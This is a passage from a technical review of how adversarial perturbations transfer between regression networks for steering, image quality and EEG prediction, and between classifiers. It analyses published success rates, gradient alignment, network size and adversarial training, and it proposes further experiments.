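| Epoch | Nvidia | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Epoch | VGG16 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Nvidia | Epoch | 9.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Nvidia | VGG16 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 | Epoch | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 | Nvidia | 30.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

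The 18 transfer success rates average 4.4%, whereas the same three attacks succeeded on at least 96% of images when the attacker had full access to the target. The 30% rate from VGG16 to Nvidia is far above the rest, and without it the average would be 2.8%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer between classifiers by arguing that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions. Deng and colleagues suggest that regression networks may instead fit different hyperplanes. If a network were linear, all the images that produce a given steering angle would lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to the input gradient. Fitting different hyperplanes would therefore mean that the networks' gradients are poorly aligned. Deng and colleagues did not measure the gradients and left the idea for future work.

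Tramèr and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of two classifiers lie close together in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. They also estimated that the perturbations that fool a classifier span about 25 dimensions, and that two classifiers share a significant fraction of these dimensions. A comparable test for steering networks would measure how far an image must move in various directions before each network's output changes by a set amount.

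### Limits of the steering test

Deng and colleagues did not transfer perturbations from the iterated sign attack or the optimisation attack that treats each image separately, because they reasoned that both need information about the driving network while the car is moving. But an attacker with a fast enough computer could run them on the source network instead. Without these attacks, the table includes no gradient-sign perturbations, the kind to which the transfer formula applies most directly.

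The attacks also aimed to shift the source's output by 0.3, which was the success threshold as well, so they left little room for a target that responds less strongly. In the one example image that Deng and colleagues show, the attacks overshot the goal on Epoch by different amounts:

| Attack | Shift on Epoch in the example | Relative response needed from a target | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
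| Optimisation, one for all images | 0.72 | 42% | 8.7% |
| Generator, one for all images | 0.51 | 59% | 3.7% |
| Generator, one per image | 0.41 | 74% | 0.7% |

The attacks that overshot more also transferred more often. This result comes from a single image, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Deng and colleagues' explanation that the optimisation attack succeeds because it distorts images more than the others do.

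They did not report the average shift in the target's output or compare the transferred perturbations with random noise of the same size. A success rate of 4% could therefore mean that most perturbations had no effect on the target, or that they often moved its output by 0.1 or 0.2.

### Shifts in image-quality scores

Liu and colleagues measured the shifts directly in a 2025 study of image-quality networks. They trained four networks on the same photos from LIVEC, which they call CLIVE. HyperIQA, DBCNN and LinearityIQA are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. LIQE is a transformer, a design that compares distant parts of an image directly. Each network was the target in turn, with the other three as sources.

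The table compares three attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03. For the sign step and the universal perturbation, it shows only the result from the source model that worked best. Liu and colleagues' attack, SEGA, averages smoothed gradients from all three source models and leaves out changes that are easy to see or have little effect. Each cell gives the average score change on a scale from 0 to 100, then the rank correlation between scores before and after the attack.

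| Target | One sign step | Universal perturbation | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 8.6; 0.825 | 16.8; 0.733 | 12.2; 0.675 |
| DBCNN | 8.0; 0.866 | 13.3; 0.747 | 10.5; 0.562 |
| LinearityIQA | 12.4; 0.709 | 15.8; 0.663 | 17.9; 0.504 |
| LIQE | 11.3; 0.909 | 6.4; 0.938 | 15.1; 0.831 |

Two other attacks, including the Perceptual Attack, left rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, so they barely changed the ranking of the photos. SEGA changed the ranking most on all four target models, although the universal perturbation changed the scores of HyperIQA and DBCNN more.

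Comparing these results with the 2024 white-box tests on LIVEC gives a rough idea of how well the gradients align. In those tests, a sign step of 0.005 moved the scores of the three convolutional networks by 19, 33 and 48 points. The transferred step was six times as large but moved them by only 8.6, 8.0 and 12.4 points. If white-box shifts grew in proportion to the budget, the transferred shifts would be 4% to 8% of the white-box shifts at the same budget. Under the transfer formula, only 52% to 54% of the gradient signs would then match, weighted by the target's gradient.

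The true alignment is probably higher, because white-box shifts are unlikely to keep growing in proportion to the budget all the way to 0.03. The two studies also trained their networks separately and averaged the shifts differently. In the steering example, even an alignment of 4% would shift the output by 0.012, about nine times the typical effect of random noise but far below the threshold.

### The effect of smoothing and averaging

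In Liu and colleagues' tests on DBCNN, smoothing and averaging gradients increased both the score changes and the disruption to the photos' ranking. An attack that used HyperIQA's gradient alone left a rank correlation of 0.836. Averaging the gradients of three source models lowered it to 0.786, smoothing HyperIQA's gradient to 0.670, and doing both to 0.571. Adding a fourth source model strengthened the attack further.

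Averaging finished perturbations, which leaves part of the budget unused, was much less effective than averaging gradients. The universal perturbation from the best source moved HyperIQA's scores by 16.8 points, but the average of the perturbations from all three sources moved them by only 4.2.

These attacks were probably visible, although Liu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the photos. A budget of 0.03 is nearly 8 brightness steps, about twice the size at which the median viewer in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed a gradient-sign pattern. Photos attacked with SEGA had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the sign step. Liu and colleagues used the same budget in all their main tests, so their results don't show how well perturbations transfer at sizes that people can't see.

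A target that is weakly affected by transferred perturbations can still be vulnerable to other attacks that don't use its gradients. Liu and colleagues compared SEGA with an attack that repeatedly submits altered photos to the target and keeps the changes that move the score. The repeated-query attack shifted DBCNN's scores by 41 points on average, about four times as far as SEGA, but took 30 seconds per photo instead of 1.3.

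### Transfer between convolutional networks and a transformer

All three sources for the attacks on LIQE were convolutional, and LIQE kept more of its original ranking than the other targets did. The universal perturbation moved its scores by 6.4 points, less than half as far as it moved the scores of any convolutional target. Liu and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation computed on convolutional networks may not match the patterns a transformer is sensitive to. They report that measurements of gradient alignment support this explanation.

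Scores can shift substantially while their ranking stays stable. On KonIQ-10k, a larger collection of rated photos, a transferred sign step moved LIQE's scores by 24.9 points and SEGA moved them by 22.1, but LIQE's rank correlations stayed above 0.8. The largest average shift for a convolutional target on this collection was 14.1 points. Both attacks lower scores above 50 and raise the rest, so if most photos started on the same side of 50, their scores would have moved in the same direction and kept roughly the same order.

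Transfer also worked from a transformer to convolutional networks. On KonIQ-10k, the transformer-based LIQE was the best source for a sign step against the convolutional networks HyperIQA and DBCNN. Differences in architecture may weaken transfer in some cases, but these results don't support a general barrier between convolutional networks and transformers.

### Transfer on underwater photos

In an underwater benchmark published in November 2026, Singh and colleagues tested transfer between five quality networks. They attacked raw photos through one network with ten gradient steps and a budget of 8/255, then scored the photos with the others. The table shows the percentage of 150 scenes in which the raw photo outscored the enhanced version that people liked best.

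| Network used for the attack | MUSIQ | LIQE | TOPIQ-NR | CLIP-IQA+ | RALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 9 | 45 | 57 | 35 |
| MUSIQ | 100 | 25 | 50 | 56 | 11 |
| LIQE | 54 | 100 | 56 | 39 | 51 |
| TOPIQ-NR | 32 | 33 | 100 | 82 | 13 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 13 | 16 | 51 | 100 | 6 |
| RALI | 61 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 100 |

Excluding the white-box results, which were all 100%, the raw photo's share of wins rose in 12 of the 20 source–target pairs and fell in the other eight. The clearest gains came from perturbations made on RALI, which raised the share from 9% to 45% on LIQE and from 33% to 61% on MUSIQ. But perturbations made on MUSIQ lowered the share on RALI from 35% to 11%.

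This asymmetry may come from the noise that the attack adds, since all five networks tend to score grainy photos lower. In a white-box attack, following the target's gradient raises the score by more than the noise lowers it. The increase may be too small to offset the noise in a transfer attack, because the source network's gradient only partly aligns with the target's.

Random noise of the same size as the attack would therefore be a better baseline than the scores without an attack. For example, if random noise at 8/255 would have cut the share of wins on MUSIQ from 33% to 15%, an attack that left it at 32% would have transferred quite well. Singh and colleagues tested stronger noise, but not noise of this size.

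Noise can also create the appearance of transfer. The attacked photos were scored with UIQM, a hand-written formula that combines measures of colour, sharpness and contrast. The raw photo's share of wins rose from 17% to between 33% and 47%, whichever network was attacked. In a separate test, mild random noise raised the UIQM score of 84% of photos, so much of the increase in wins may come from the added grain rather than from any similarity between UIQM and the networks.

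### Transfer between simple models of brain signals

Perturbations may transfer more readily between simple models. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* describes transfer tests between ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Both models predicted a person's reaction time from brain signals. Perturbations made on either model substantially raised the average output of the other, although less than a white-box attack did. Meng and colleagues plotted these averages but did not report how often the transferred attacks reached their target of 0.2.

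The two models had less scope to differ from each other than the steering networks did. Each was trained on roughly 400 to 760 recordings of one person, with at most 128 input values per recording, whereas the steering networks were trained on 33,805 frames with 49,152 values each. When a linear model has more input values than training examples, the data leave part of its gradient undetermined, and something similar may happen in deep networks.

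The white-box results also suggest that transfer should be stronger from ridge regression to the network than the other way round. An optimisation attack needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 6.8 to shift ridge regression's output by 0.2, but only 3.7 to shift the network's output by the same amount. Transfer to the network therefore combines longer perturbations with a more sensitive target. If gradient alignment is the same both ways, a perturbation made on ridge regression should move the network's output about three times as far as one made on the network moves ridge regression's.

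### Why classifiers seem to share perturbations more often

Some classifier studies report much higher transfer rates. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven classifiers on four collections of medical images. Perturbations made on one convolutional network caused errors in another 72% to 82% of the time. Between transformers, the rate was 91% to 93%. Curl and colleagues did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

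These rates are poor evidence of transfer. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ordinary photos and did not retrain them to recognise the medical categories. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine categories, so random guesses would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time. The researchers counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report how often the networks were wrong before it. The success rate also hardly changed when the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, as one would expect if most answers were wrong even without the attack.

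*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides a better comparison because it reports accuracy without an attack. Attacks transferred very strongly between CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design trained from different random initial weights. One classifier was 92.7% accurate on ordinary photos. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 32.9% on photos altered by a single sign step computed on another of the classifiers, and to 6.6% with seven steps. A seven-step white-box attack reduced it to 1.2%.

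Part of the gap comes from how researchers define success. Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 on a range from −1 to 1 corresponds to 15 points on a quality scale from 0 to 100. On LIVEC, a transferred sign step moved scores by 8 to 12 points on average, so it would fall short of that threshold on a typical photo. SEGA's average shifts of 17.9 points on LinearityIQA and 15.1 points on LIQE would pass.

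Transfer results depend on the definition of success for classifiers too. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large study in which perturbations designed to produce a particular wrong label did not transfer between architectures. Transfer is much easier to achieve when any wrong label counts.

Two of the three attacks that Deng and colleagues transferred use a universal perturbation, which can't exploit each image's own gradient. This restriction doesn't seem to explain their low success rates, because both transferred better than the third attack, in which a generator makes a separate perturbation for each image. In Liu and colleagues' tests on LIVEC, the universal perturbation also moved the scores of all three convolutional targets further than the sign step did.

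The choice of attack algorithm could still affect transfer. Deng and colleagues used neither smoothing nor averaging over several sources, both of which helped against DBCNN. They also left out the iterated sign attack, although repeated steps greatly strengthened transfer between Mądry and colleagues' classifiers. A generator network trained against one steering network may exploit quirks that other networks don't share, which would explain its particularly low transfer rates.

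Regression networks may also have less similar gradients than classifiers. The estimate of 4% to 8% for quality networks is lower than the average cosine of 0.21 that Adam and colleagues measured between digit classifiers. But each pair of their classifiers started from the same initial weights, while the quality networks had different architectures, so the difference could come from the choice of networks rather than from regression itself.

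A fairer test would apply the same measure to regression networks and classifiers. For each image, researchers could divide the shift in the target's output under a sign step computed from another network's gradient by the shift under a step of the same size computed from the target's own gradient. For a small budget, this ratio measures gradient alignment and doesn't depend on a threshold. It works for steering angles, quality scores and a classifier's continuous class scores. Deng, Liu, Singh, Meng and their colleagues did not report this ratio.

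Thresholds and attack types explain some of the apparent gap, but these tests can't determine whether regression networks have less similar gradients. They do rule out the strongest version of the hyperplane conjecture, that perturbations never transfer between regression networks.

### Network size

Deng and colleagues suggest that larger steering networks produce perturbations that transfer better and are themselves harder to attack. VGG16 has 68 million weights, Epoch has 34 million and Nvidia has 6 million. The evidence for the first claim is mainly the 30% success rate of perturbations transferred from VGG16 to Nvidia. But for all three attacks, perturbations made on Nvidia transferred better to Epoch than those made on VGG16, and better to VGG16 than those made on Epoch.

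The smallest network was the better source in all six of these comparisons. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that perturbations from simpler classifiers usually transfer better.

The evidence that VGG16 is harder to attack is somewhat stronger. Transferred attacks succeeded on it 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% on Epoch and 6.8% on Nvidia. The white-box sign attack was also least successful on VGG16, possibly because its input gradient is smaller. But the three networks differ in the number and arrangement of their layers as well as in how many weights they have. Any of these differences could affect the gradient's length or direction, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

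Mądry and colleagues made most layers of their CIFAR-10 classifier ten times as wide to change its size without changing its basic design. They trained narrow and wide versions with either normal training or adversarial training, which used images altered by an iterated attack. The table shows accuracy under seven-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. In the transfer tests, the attacks were generated on a separately trained classifier of the same width and training method.

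| Training | Width | No attack | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial | Narrow | 79.4% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' wide classifiers were more vulnerable to each other's perturbations than their narrow ones were, although the paper concludes that greater capacity weakens transfer. Perturbations from wide classifiers also reduced the accuracy of narrow classifiers to 1.4%, compared with 6.6% for perturbations from narrow classifiers.

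With adversarial training, the wide classifier was more accurate than the narrow one under the transfer attack, but it was also more accurate without the attack. The attack removed 27% of the narrow classifier's original accuracy and 26% of the wide one's, so width made almost no difference to the relative loss.

The transferred perturbations reduced the wide classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, whereas the white-box attack left 4.1%. The white-box attack was therefore not as strong as it could have been, because an attacker with full access could also have used the transferred perturbations.

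Mądry and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits add a little support for their conclusion. When they enlarged an already large network, its accuracy on transferred perturbations rose slightly. The effect of size may therefore depend on the task and on how wide the network already is.

Newer comparisons don't always separate size from architecture either. Curl and colleagues found ResNet50 the hardest convolutional target and Inception-v3 the easiest, but those networks differ in design. To isolate the effect of size in regression, researchers could train several versions of the Nvidia steering network on the same frames, changing only the layer width, and then measure the output shift for every pair.

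### Initial weights and training data

Two networks with the same design and training data can have different gradients if their initial weights differ. Mądry and colleagues compared two copies of a digit classifier that differed only in their initial weights. The input gradients of the two copies were somewhat correlated on the same image, while gradients from different images were not. This result and the strong transfer between copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier suggest that different initial weights alone don't prevent transfer in classifiers.

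Deng and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on copies of the same steering network. Its result would help explain their table. If perturbations transferred well between two copies of Epoch but poorly from Epoch to Nvidia, the difference in architecture would be the likely cause. If they transferred poorly even between the copies, different random initial weights alone would be enough to make the gradients differ.

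*Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes transfer between classifiers trained on different datasets and by different learning methods. In each comparison in the regression tests by Deng and Liu and their colleagues, the networks learned from the same images, so different data can't explain the weak transfer. Singh and colleagues used networks that other researchers had already trained, so both data and architecture may have affected their results.

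None of the regression tests described above changes only the training data. Researchers could do this by splitting the Udacity recordings into two sets and training the same steering network on each, starting from the same initial weights. Splitting by whole drives would be better than splitting by individual frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Training objectives and adversarial training

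Liu and colleagues trained each quality network with its developers' released code, so the training objective changed along with the architecture. LinearityIQA, for example, is trained with its own loss function, while LIQE is trained on several related tasks at once. Either difference could change which patterns a network uses. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to train one architecture with each objective.

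Adversarial training clearly affects transfer between classifiers. The table shows results from Mądry and colleagues' narrow CIFAR-10 classifiers under seven-step transfer attacks.

| Target's training | No attack | Source with ordinary training | Source with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 6.6% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 78.1% | 57.7% |

Perturbations made on an ordinary classifier reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while those made on another adversarially trained classifier reduced it by 21.7 points. The target was the same in both cases, so its gradient length can't explain the difference. More likely, the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers are more similar to each other than to those of ordinary classifiers.

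This finding affects how researchers should test defences, because an adversarially trained network can appear almost immune to perturbations from ordinary sources while those from a better-matched source do real damage. Deng and colleagues retrained their steering networks on attacked images but did not transfer perturbations between the retrained networks. The same caution would apply to quality networks trained with a gradient penalty, since the penalty is equivalent to adversarial training to first order.

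Some driving networks learn by reinforcement learning instead of copying recorded steering. The network tries actions in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase its reward. Different algorithms could give networks with the same layers different gradients. Deng, Liu, Singh, Meng and their colleagues tested no such networks, so their results don't show whether changing only the learning algorithm would weaken transfer between image-based controllers.

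That experiment would need careful design because each algorithm leads the car through different scenes and so produces different training images. Researchers could reduce the problem by training every network on the same stored set of images, actions and rewards. They could then attack each network on the same test frames and measure how far each perturbation moves the other networks' steering outputs.
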